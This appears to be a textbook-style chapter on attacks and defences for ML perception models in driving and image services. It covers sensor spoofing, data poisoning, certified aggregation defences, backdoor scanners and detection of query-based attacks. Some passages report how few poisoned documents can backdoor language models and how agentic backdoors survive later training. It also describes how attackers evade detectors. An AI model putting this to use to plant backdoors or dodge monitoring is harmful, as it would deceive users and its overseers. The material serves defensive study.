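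Laser pulses do not pass through cars, so a LiDAR system can use this to check whether a detected car is real. A real car nearby returns many points and leaves a shadow behind it from which few or no points return. A laser attacker can create only a limited number of false points. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that detectors still accepted sparse clusters as nearby cars, because distant and partly hidden cars look similar. Their attack succeeded about 80% of the time. They then added CARLO, which checks for pulses that seem to have passed through the supposed car, and the success rate fell to 5.5%.

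Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2021) extended this idea to smaller objects in *Shadow-Catcher*. Their check calculates where an object's shadow should be and examines the points inside it. On KITTI, a public set of recorded drives, it distinguished false shadows from genuine ones with more than 94% accuracy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. They also tested it against attackers who knew how it worked and tried to make it reject real objects, and it held up well. However, accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms in one figure, and the two errors have very different consequences for a moving car.

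Both LiDAR checks are hard to evade with a laser, because the attacker would have to suppress the real echoes behind a false car as well as add new ones. It is easier to put a real object on the road, such as a cardboard box, which casts a proper shadow even if the detector misidentifies it. A shadow check also cannot catch an obstacle that the detector has missed, because it only examines objects the detector has found.

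### Deceiving the camera and LiDAR together

Comparing sensors can reveal some attacks that pass these checks. To defeat the comparison, an attacker has to produce compatible errors in both sensors at the same place and time. Doing this with two separate devices would require precise coordination, but a single object avoids this problem because its shape determines the LiDAR points and affects its appearance in the camera image.

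Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They started with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted its shape by small steps. In outline, they searched for a shape *s* that minimised

E [ *F*( *C*(*s*, *t*), *L*(*s*, *t*) ) ],

where *C* and *L* simulate the camera image and LiDAR points from viewpoint *t*, *F* is the fusion system's confidence that an obstacle is present, and E is the average over viewpoints. The attacker needs to know the fusion system well enough to follow its gradients. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several objects and fusion methods. In simulation, a vehicle running industry-grade driving software hit the object every time. The team also 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real sensors.

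Only three of the 48 studies catalogued by Khan and colleagues tested attacks that altered both camera and LiDAR data. This may be partly because the experiments are difficult, so the small number is weak evidence that combining the two sensors is safe.

*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng et al., 2023) showed that a patch aimed at the camera alone can defeat some camera-LiDAR systems. The attack worked because the fusion model relied heavily on the camera, which is the cheapest sensor to attack.

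### What radar adds to a camera

Some systems that combine cameras with radar also depend heavily on the camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that detect objects and three that estimate distances, using the nuScenes recordings. They attacked one sensor at a time, with eight kinds of camera attack, mostly blurring, and three kinds of radar attack (false distances, missing points and ghost points).

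The camera attacks did much more damage than the radar attacks. In the CRN detector, the strongest vertical blurring cut average precision by 25%, while errors of 200% in the radar distances cut it by 8% and removing 70% of the radar points cut it by 3%. In a distance estimator called Cam&mmWave, the same blurring made the average error five times as large, while the worst radar distance errors increased it by 13%. Moderate blurring was enough to cause most of the harm.

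Radar attacks had little effect because the systems made little use of radar. The detectors usually use the camera image to determine where an object might be, then keep only the radar points that match. This filtering discards most false radar points, but also true ones that could have revealed an object missing from the camera image. Resistance to false radar signals is therefore no reason to expect radar to compensate for an attacked camera.

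The comparison is limited because none of the attacks used the models' internals or aimed at a particular error, so a better-informed attacker could probably do more damage through either sensor. Zhou and colleagues also changed the radar points directly in the recordings, without transmitting any signals. Still, the severe failures under plain blurring show that a second sensor does not make a system robust. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, also lists fragile fusion among the field's neglected problems.

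### A guarantee when every sensor is altered

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides a provable defence against attacks on several kinds of data at once. It treats each input as a collection of elements, such as pixels, LiDAR points or frames of sound. The system repeatedly picks a small random sample of elements from each kind of data, has the model classify each sample and returns the most common answer. If the attacker has changed only a few elements, most samples will contain none of the changed ones.

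Suppose data of kind *i* has *nᵢ* elements, the system samples *kᵢ* of them, and the attacker can change any *rᵢ*. The probability that a sample avoids every changed element is

*q* = product over *i* of C(*nᵢ* − *rᵢ*, *kᵢ*) / C(*nᵢ*, *kᵢ*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* elements from *a*. Let *p*_A be the probability of the leading answer and *p*_B that of the runner-up. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the answer cannot change if

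*p*_A − *p*_B ≥ 2(1 − *q*).

In the worst case, the attacker controls the answers for the share 1 − *q* of samples that contain a changed element. Moving that share from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by 2(1 − *q*), which explains the factor of 2.

In one experiment, the model recognised emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. The system sampled 5 of the video frames and 1,000 of the audio frames. If the attacker changes eight frames of each kind, *q* is about 0.61, so the leading answer needs a margin of 0.78. Under these conditions, MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of test clips, while randomized ablation, an earlier method that samples from all the data as one pool, certified none.

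With ten changed frames of each kind, the required margin rises to 0.93 and MMCert's certified accuracy falls to zero. The experiments used only 100 samples per clip, too few to establish that margin even when all 100 answers agree. More samples would help a little. If the attacker can only add frames, more than 40% of clips are still certified with ten of each kind.

The results were less promising in a second experiment, where the model marked the drivable area of a road using a colour image and a depth image. Each image had 465,750 pixels, of which 9,000 were sampled from the colour image and 1,000 from the depth image. The required margin reaches 1, the largest possible, when the attacker can change about 30 pixels in each image. A patch covering 2% of the image changes more than 9,000 pixels. MMCert's proof covers changes to both sensors at once, which PatchCleanser's does not, but at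 these settings it would not cover even a small sticker.

Using the formula, Wang and colleagues found that the system should sample fewer elements from whichever kind of data the attacker can alter more freely, as long as accuracy without an attack remains acceptable.

### Training one channel at the expense of another

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Shaojie Wang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training on models that detect objects from camera and LiDAR data. Training against attacks on one channel often made the model more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Even if cameras are the easiest sensors to attack, training the company's model on altered camera images and unaltered LiDAR data could therefore make it more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks.

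A plausible explanation is that the model learns to rely less on the channel that is often wrong during training and more on the other, which was never attacked in training. A company that tested only camera attacks would record an improvement and miss the new weakness in LiDAR.

Restricting the training attacks to the area around each car protected the model better and did less harm to the other channel. Training against attacks on both channels together also reduced the side effects, but it did not make the models much more robust overall. Joint training is probably the safer choice for the road-sign service, provided the company tests the sensors both separately and together.

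### When the camera shows a clear road and LiDAR an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 54 km/h, or 15 metres per second. Its camera software estimates that the road is clear for 80 metres. Its LiDAR software reports an obstacle at 40 metres. A measure of disagreement that Zhou and colleagues suggest for cameras and radar can be applied here too:

*e* = |*d*_C − *d*_L| / (*σ*_C + *σ*_L),

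where *d*_C and *d*_L are the two distances and *σ*_C and *σ*_L their uncertainties. If the uncertainties are 4.9 metres for the camera and 0.1 metres for the LiDAR, *e* = 40/5 = 8, a very large conflict.

The value of *e* is the same whether a laser has created a false obstacle, a patch has hidden a real one from the camera, or the LiDAR has picked up a cloud of exhaust without any attack. The LiDAR's smaller uncertainty does not show that its reading is correct, because an attacker can place false points precisely.

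| Response | If the obstacle is false | If the obstacle is real | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the camera | The vehicle continues safely | The vehicle hits it | A patch can cause a collision |
| Brake hard | The vehicle stops for nothing | The vehicle stops in time | A laser can stop traffic or cause a rear-end collision |
| Slow down and check again | A short delay | The vehicle can still stop, if there is enough room | Little use at high speed or short range |
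| Consult radar | Radar may show a clear road | Radar may confirm the obstacle | Extra equipment, and some car radars ignore stationary objects |
| Hand over to a driver | A short interruption | The driver may react in time | Needs an attentive driver and several seconds |

Let π be the probability that the obstacle is real, given the conflict. If a collision costs *H* and an unnecessary emergency stop costs *B*, braking hard is better than continuing when

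π > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a collision is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the vehicle should brake whenever π exceeds about 1%. This rule makes sense when conflicts are rare. But an attacker who learns it can use a laser to stop one vehicle after another, and those stops may add up to considerable harm.

At this speed, the vehicle has time for a better option, which is to slow gently while it checks the obstacle. If it slows for one second at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 14 metres and is then moving at 13 metres per second. Braking hard from there, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 12 metres, so it can still stop 14 metres short of the obstacle. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second provides ten more scans during the gentle slowing. The vehicle can use them to check whether the obstacle has a shadow behind it and stays in place as the angle changes. At 108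 km/h, hard braking alone would take 64 metres, leaving no time to check.

Zhou and colleagues propose a more gradual response for camera-radar systems. Software would predict the current scene from earlier frames, estimate which sensor departs further from the prediction and reduce that sensor's influence. If one sensor became useless, the system would switch to the other. They have not tested this design, and it could fail if the attack had also affected the earlier frames. An attacker could also try to make the system reduce the influence of the accurate sensor.

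When recordings come back for the monthly retraining, the company has more time than the vehicle had to resolve disagreements between sensors. It can hold back every recording that contains one until someone has checked what was on the road, which keeps the error out of the training data.

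## Limiting the effect of poisoned training data

Holding back recordings in which the sensors disagree will not keep out all poisoned data. A real stop sign with a false label produces matching camera and LiDAR data, and so does one with a small mark that an attacker plans to use later as a trigger. The company needs further defences, which can act on the data, the training method, the finished model or its inputs.

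### What the attacker must control

| Aim of the poisoning | What the attacker must control in training | What the attacker must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | Enough examples to affect many answers | Nothing |
| Change the answer for particular inputs | A few examples, often similar to the target | Nothing, but the attacker must know the target in advance |
| Plant a backdoor | Examples that link the trigger to the wanted answer | Get the trigger into a later input |

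The company can detect a fall in overall accuracy by testing each new model on photographs it trusts. Checking labels may not reveal the cause. Kapoor and colleagues describe WaveFuzz, which makes classifiers less accurate by adding inaudible changes to the sound recordings they are trained on, while leaving the labels correct.

Backdoors and attacks on particular inputs hardly change a model's score on a general accuracy test. Someone who wants the road-sign model to misread one unusual sign at one junction could contribute mislabelled photographs of similar signs to its training data. Researchers call such an attack "triggerless" because the attacker never touches the sign.

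### Controlling where the data comes from

Outsiders can get data into large public collections cheaply. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for about $60. LAION-400M is a list of links to pictures, so an attacker who buys an expired web domain can replace the pictures that the list's compilers saw there. Checking each downloaded file against a digital fingerprint of the original would reveal the change, but it would also reject pictures that had been harmlessly resized.

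Attackers can also poison training data through comments on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text injected in this way has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set for language models. An attacker would therefore need to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the set. According to the paper, automated commenting could reach that number, and the usual quality filters did not seem to flag the injected text as low quality.

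The road-sign company has more control over its training data than someone who collects text from the web. It can accept recordings only from registered vehicles, limit how many it takes from each one, and log which vehicle sent each recording so that it can later remove everything from a suspect vehicle. An attacker then needs many vehicles instead of one. But none of this helps if the attacker alters a sign beside a busy road, because honest drivers will record it.

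### Filtering the training set

A filter is meant to remove poisoned examples before the company trains the model it will use. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes several filters that rely on how a backdoored model processes its own training data. The model classifies a clean speed limit sign by its shape and digits, but it classifies a poisoned stop sign with the same label by its trigger. The two signs should therefore produce different internal features, even though the model gives the same answer for both.

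Tran, Li and Madry (2018) used this regularity in a filter called spectral signatures. The defender trains a first model on all the data and then examines each class separately:

1. Record the features *h*(*xᵢ*) of every example in the class and compute their mean, *μ*.
2. Find the direction *v* in which the features vary most.
3. Give each example the score ((*h*(*xᵢ*) − *μ*) · *v*)².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again. Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times the largest share that they assumed an attacker could poison.

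If a share *ε* of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned and clean examples have mean features a distance *D* apart, the poisoning adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*D*² to the variance in the direction between the two means. The poisoning stands out when this added variance exceeds the features' natural variance, *σ*². With 5% of the class poisoned, *D* has to exceed about 4.6*σ*.

Attackers can reduce *D*. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) put the trigger on some training images without changing their labels, so that the model could not rely on the trigger alone. They also used a weaker trigger in training than in the later attack. The poisoned images then kept more of the features of ordinary ones, and filters based on separating poisoned from ordinary images often failed completely. These filters included spectral signatures and activation clustering, which divides the features of each class into two groups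 and checks how clearly they separate.

Researchers have also bypassed filters meant to catch poisoning that lowers overall accuracy. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poisoned examples to get past several common filters. Adding only 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. A company may still want a filter because it is cheap and stops careless attackers, but these results give it little reason to rely on one against an attacker who knows how the filter works.

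### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, took a different approach, which does not require the defender to recognise poisoned examples. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) limits how much of the system any one example can affect:

1. A fixed rule assigns every training example to one of *k* parts. For images, the rule adds up all the pixel values, divides by *k* and takes the remainder. With 50 parts, an image whose values add up to 1,234,567 goes into part 17.
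2. The defender trains a separate model on each part. Sorting the examples and fixing the random numbers used in training ensures that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Every model classifies the new input, and the system returns the most common answer. In a tie, it chooses the class with the lower number.

The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on that example. If the company assigned images to the parts in turn, one inserted image would move every later image to a different part and could change all 50 models. Under the fixed rule, an inserted image changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

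Let *n*_A be the number of votes for the winning answer and *n*_B the number for its closest rival, with one vote added to a rival that would win a tie. The answer cannot change as long as the number of examples that the attacker inserts or deletes is no more than

*r* = ⌊(*n*_A − *n*_B) / 2⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Suppose 35 of the 50 models output "stop", 10 output "speed limit" and 5 output other labels. One poisoned example can at most turn a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap of 25 by two. After 12 such examples the vote is 23 to 22, so the result is still "stop". A thirteenth could make it 22 to 23. The attacker would have to place the 13 examples in 13 different parts, which is possible by adjusting their pixel values. Each would also have to change its model's output, which is much harder.

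Altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the original leaves one part and the altered version may enter another. The certificate for 12 insertions or deletions therefore covers only six alterations.

The company can calculate *r* for any customer's upload, whereas PatchCleanser's condition requires a photograph with a known label. DPA's guarantee is that training on clean data would have given the same answer, which may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data. A sticker that fools an unpoisoned model is an evasion attack, and DPA does not protect against it.

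Counting individual images works poorly for the road-sign service because one vehicle can send hundreds of frames of the same altered sign. The company could assign all recordings from a vehicle to the same part of the training data, using an identity that the attacker cannot forge. The same argument would then apply to the number of poisoned vehicles, but an altered sign that many vehicles pass would still affect many parts.

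### What partitioning costs

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German road signs). The last column below shows how many training examples an attacker could insert or delete with at least half of the test images still getting a correct and certified answer.

| Data | Models | Accuracy without poisoning | Poisoned examples tolerated for half the images |
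|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | Half never reached |
| GTSRB, 39,209 images | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

With *k* models, no certificate can exceed *k*/2, so large guarantees require many models. But using more models leaves each with less training data. When the data is split into 100 parts, a road-sign model receives about 390 images for 43 kinds of sign, an average of nine per kind. The models' answers become so unreliable that the winning margins shrink, which lowers the certificates.

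Even the better settings reduce accuracy substantially. DPA with 50 models classified 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and protected against a handful of poisoned images among 50,000. The undefended network in the earlier comparison of evasion defences classified 94.8% correctly, although it was a different kind of network. On the road signs, the loss of accuracy may be acceptable for a system that has other ways to check its answers, but hardly acceptable for a car that depends on the model alone.

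*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) presents Finite Aggregation, which improves the guarantee without lowering accuracy. It splits the training data into smaller parts than DPA does and gives each part to *d* models. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, there are 1,600 models and a poisoned example reaches 32 of them, the same one-in-50 share as in DPA with 50 models. DPA's guarantee assumes that each poisoned example turns a vote for the winning answer into one for its rival. Finite Aggregation's guarantee can account for how each group of 32 models voted, and the attacker gains less from models that already disagreed with the winning answer.

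With 50 models, DPA certified 74.15% of road-sign images against ten poisoned examples and 64.14% against 15. Finite Aggregation raised these figures to 76.26% and 66.32% with almost the same accuracy on clean data, but it uses 1,600 models, so training takes 32 times as long. At the 2.64 minutes per model that Levine and Feizi reported for their 50 road-sign models, training time on one graphics processor would rise from about two hours to 70. A company that retrains monthly could accept that, but it would also have to run all 1,600 models on every customer's upload.

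Much larger guarantees are possible if the attacker can change only labels. In Levine and Feizi's label-only version, every model learns visual features from all the images without their labels, then learns the labels only from its own part of the training data. With 400 models, it classified 95.80% of road signs correctly, and half the images had classifications certified to withstand at least 176 changed labels. This would protect the company against a dishonest labeller, but not against new images from an attacker's vehicle.

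Defending against label changes may not require so many models. DPA's proof assumes that a single changed label can change a model's answer, which is usually far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many label changes each model could withstand. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 2, with one other answer. An attacker has to change three votes, so the original method certifies two label changes. If the defender can prove that changing any model's vote takes at least 20 label changes, the attacker needs at least 60, and the certificate rises to 59.

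On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using this calculation certified against up to 26.5% more label changes, in the median case, than splitting it into 1,000 parts without the calculation. The exact calculation applies only to an idealised, infinitely wide network, so finite networks need a looser version. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partitioning as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

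There may be a limit to how much such defences can improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to answer a question correctly, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. If that is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when they use the most efficient learner. Rare road signs would then be hard to protect with any defence, because the company has few examples of them.

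Partitioning can also work better in practice than its proof guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested 20 language models that voted on each word fragment. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data recording which answers people prefer, to make the models bring up a chosen subject. In one setting, the attack's success rate fell from 35.7% on a single model to 1.49% on the 20 together. That much poison, spread over 20 parts, would normally reach every model, so the certificate could not have guaranteed this result. The test used an existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do better.

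Data whose examples depend on one another is harder to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) considers networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Simply dividing the links into more than about 30 parts made the combined models less accurate than a model that ignored links. The paper's method brought accuracy back to about 70–80%, but it gave almost no useful guarantee against even one change when the attacker could change both labels and links.

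### Why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share

DPA's certificate holds up to a certain number of poisoned examples, whereas a filter such as spectral signatures assumes they make up no more than a certain share of the training set. These limits differ greatly when the training set is large. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested.

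The experiments used 72 models trained from scratch, in four sizes. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training text also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

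The team measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of each model's output. An increase of 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

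Suppose a defence tolerates poisoning of up to 0.1% of the training text. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. The developer cannot conclude that an attacker needs anywhere near that many documents, because 250 are enough.

Such a small share is also hard to detect statistically. Poisoned examples made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the same share of a class were poisoned, a filter like spectral signatures would need the poisoned examples to lie about 790*σ* from the clean ones before they dominated the variance, compared with 4.6*σ* at 5%. Filters that look for other signs could still find the poisoned examples.

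DPA's proof covers a fixed number of poisoned examples, so adding clean data does not weaken it, but the method would be impractical here. A certificate against 250 documents needs at least 500 models. Dividing the largest model's 260 billion training tokens among them would leave 520 million each, which at the same ratio of tokens to parameters is enough for models of only 26 million parameters.

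The experiments covered simple behaviours, so other backdoors may need more than 250 documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether backdoors from the initial training would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that some backdoors planted during initial training survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. With one kind of trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) took the attacker's chosen action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest (0.6 billion). Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor.

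Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not test whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as training sets grow. When 0.0005% of the training data was poisoned, the largest model still sometimes took the attacker's action. That share is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used.

The share does matter when the aim is to lower overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

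Δ ≈ *Cεᵃ*,

where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and training time. If *a* were 1.5, for example, removing half the poisoned text would reduce the damage by almost two thirds. Against a backdoor, the same filter might achieve nothing, because removing half of 500 poisoned documents leaves 250.

### Inspecting the trained model

A company that uses somebody else's model may not be able to examine the training data. Neural Cleanse, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, instead searches the finished model for signs of a trigger. It assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut, a small pattern that makes the model assign almost any input containing it to the attacker's chosen class.

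For each class *t*, the method searches for a mask *m* and a pattern *p* that minimise

E [ *L*( *f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*), *t* ) ] + λ Σ|*m*|.

The first term rewards patterns that make the model answer *t*, the second penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance between them. The defender then looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Suppose the median mask for the 43 road signs covers 60 pixels, with a median deviation of 8, but the mask for "speed limit 80" covers only 12. The anomaly score is (60 − 12)/(1.4826 × 8), or about 4, and the method flags any score above 2.

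WaNet, a backdoor attack that Nguyen and Tran published in 2021, uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger, so there is no small pattern to find. In their tests, Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoored models.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the TrojAI programme to test inspection methods on a large scale. NIST prepared collections of models, about half of them backdoored, and research teams submitted programs to identify the backdoored ones. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported leading results on more than 4,000 image models from the first four rounds. Piccolo, a scanner for language models that Liu, Shen and colleagues published in 2022, was more than 90% accurate in most tests on 3,839 models from TrojAI and other sources.

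These are good results, but the teams had practised on labelled models made by the same process as the test models. The road-sign company would have no such examples of its attacker's work. It would also face a different proportion of backdoored models. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, a scanner that errs 10% of the time produces about 100 false alarms for each backdoored model.

BackdoorBench, a 2022 study also led by Wu, compared defences more widely. It tested eight attacks against nine defences, and with no defence, using five poisoning rates, five network designs and four sets of images, for a total of 8,000 combinations. Poisoning a larger share of the images did not always make an attack more successful, because some defences then found the poisoned images more easily. A defence that does well when 10% of the images are poisoned may therefore do worse at 0.1%, and an attacker can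 choose the lower share.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that inspection cannot always find a backdoor. Its first construction adds a check for a digital signature to any classifier. The classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, which only the attacker can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the model cannot, in any reasonable time, find an input that reveals the backdoor, but someone who reads the model's code might notice the check.

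Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the complete model and its training data, but only for certain simple kinds of network. The attacker draws random numbers used in training from a distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the one an honest trainer would use.

The proof rules out an efficient inspection method that is guaranteed to find every backdoor, but scanners do find many ordinary attacks. The proof assumes that the attacker trains the model, so it does not apply to a company that trains its own model and controls the random numbers, even if an attacker contributes some of the recordings. It also leaves open the possibility of removing a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues published methods for doing this in 2024, though only for some simple mathematical functions.

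### Watching for triggers in use

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed STRIP, a check that the company could apply to each customer's upload. STRIP blends the upload with many other photographs and has the model classify each blend. The answers vary for an ordinary photograph, because other objects cover parts of it, but a strong trigger keeps them the same. Gao and colleagues reported that STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images when they set it to reject 1% of ordinary ones.

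STRIP depends on the trigger surviving when inputs are blended. WaNet's trigger, a slight bending of the image, does not survive this, and the attack evaded both STRIP and Neural Cleanse. Some triggers also look normal, so a monitor that looks for strange inputs is unlikely to reject them. Hu and colleagues, for example, used file paths containing a particular company's name, which can appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker.

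### Sound, LiDAR and radio data

Most of this evidence comes from images and text, and Wu and colleagues limited their survey to image classification. Gao and colleagues, however, later tested a version of STRIP on spoken commands, though it would not help against WaveFuzz, which uses no trigger. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) planted a backdoor in a radio signal classifier and found that clustering the model's internal activations could reveal the backdoor even when few examples were poisoned.

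Zhen Xiang, David Miller and colleagues (2021) adapted the search for a hidden trigger to models that classify three-dimensional point clouds, looking for a small cluster of added points instead of a patch of pixels. They tested it on points taken from computer models of objects, which lack the gaps and noise of LiDAR recordings from a moving car. Comparable tests on car radar are hard to find.

DPA's proof applies to any digital data that the defender can sort and divide by a fixed rule, including LiDAR and radar recordings. The company cannot tell from the image experiments how much accuracy an obstacle detector would lose if each model were trained on only a fiftieth of the recordings.

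## Detecting attackers who probe a model with queries

An attacker who cannot reach the road-sign company's training data can still open a customer account and query the finished model. In the earlier example, an attacker uploaded thousands of nearly identical images of a stop sign until they found a pattern that the model misread. The company receives all these uploads, so it can look for runs of similar images and refuse to answer them. This works as a tactic-level defence only if attackers cannot easily succeed without similar queries.

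### Why probing produces similar queries

A black-box attacker has to measure how each change to an image affects the model's answer. If *s*(*x*) is the score that the service returns for "stop", the attacker can change the image by a small step of size σ in a direction *u* and calculate

slope along *u* ≈ (*s*(*x* + σ*u*) − *s*(*x*)) / σ.

If a step of 0.01 lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.97, the slope is −1. That covers only one direction, and even a small colour image has thousands. NES (natural evolution strategies), a common attack, therefore averages over *n* random directions:

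gradient ≈ (1 / σ*n*) Σ *s*(*x* + σ*uᵢ*) *uᵢ*.

A large σ mixes in the slope further from *x*, so the attacker gets the most accurate estimate with a small σ, which makes the uploads nearly identical.

If the service returns only labels, the attacker cannot see small changes in the score, such as a drop of 0.01. One way to estimate them is to send many slight variations of an image and count how often each label comes back. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes default settings in which NES does this for four directions with 50 variations each, so a single step takes 200 queries.

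Other attacks trace the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one label to another. The attacker starts with a photograph of a speed limit sign and blends it with the stop sign, halving the gap each time to locate the boundary. After ten halvings, the images on either side of the boundary are about a thousandth of the original distance apart. The attacker then moves along the boundary in small steps, looking for an image close to the stop sign that the model still labels "speed limit".

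Attack traffic from these searches looks very different from ordinary traffic. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet photographs.

Only an attacker who wants the model to misread a particular image needs such a search. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that if a model is 92% accurate, an attacker who will accept any mistake can expect to find one after trying about 13 ordinary photographs.

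### Recording queries by account

A stateful defence keeps a record of past queries and compares each new query with it. It has four main parts: a feature extractor that reduces each query to a short description, a store of earlier descriptions, a measure of similarity, and a response to queries that are too similar to earlier ones. The 2019 detector and Blacklight differ in all four parts.

| Part | Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector | Blacklight |
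|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | A neural network that turns an image into 256 numbers | A procedure that turns an image into 50 hash values |
| Query store | Separate for each account | Shared by all accounts |
| Similarity measure | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | Number of hash values shared with the closest earlier query |
| Response | Cancel the account | Reject the query |

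Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained their feature extractor on pairs of images. One kind of pair contained an image and an altered copy, with descriptions *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the other contained two different images, with descriptions *e*₃ and *e*₄. Training minimised

‖*e*₁ − *e*₂‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*₃ − *e*₄‖²),

which brings matching descriptions together and pushes different ones at least a distance *m* apart. They set the alarm threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if somebody sent them all in random order.

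In tests on CIFAR-10, attackers who saw only labels still succeeded every time, but they raised many alarms and would lose an account with each one. The Boundary Attack, which follows the decision boundary, raised 288 alarms on average, and the label-only version of NES raised 6,377.

The researchers then attacked their own defence with a method they called query blinding. The attacker alters each upload, for example by brightening it, so that it looks less like earlier ones but probably still gets the same label. The most effective version used a neural network to make the alterations. It succeeded 76% of the time and raised 97 alarms on average. A detector that compared raw pixels would have raised only 12 alarms, so the trained feature extractor improved detection considerably.

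The cost of an account determines whether losing 97 or 288 of them would stop an attacker. The Boundary Attack made about 14,720 queries per success and triggered an alarm roughly every 51 queries, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts again with each new account. Needing 288 accounts is a serious obstacle if the road-sign company checks a payment card for every customer, but not if a script can open accounts for almost nothing, since each new account allows 50 queries with no risk of an alarm.

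Li, Shan and colleagues tested the detector against attackers who switched to a new account after each alarm. It flagged fewer than 2% of their queries, consistent with one alarm per 51 queries, and between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded.

Newer attacks need even fewer accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues spread six standard attacks over several accounts without disguising the queries. The attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of images and used between 2 and 21 accounts on average. Some had an easier task than the 2019 attacks, because they could use scores or could succeed with any wrong answer rather than a chosen one. But the company may well face attackers with the same advantages, because its service returns scores.

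### Blacklight's shared record

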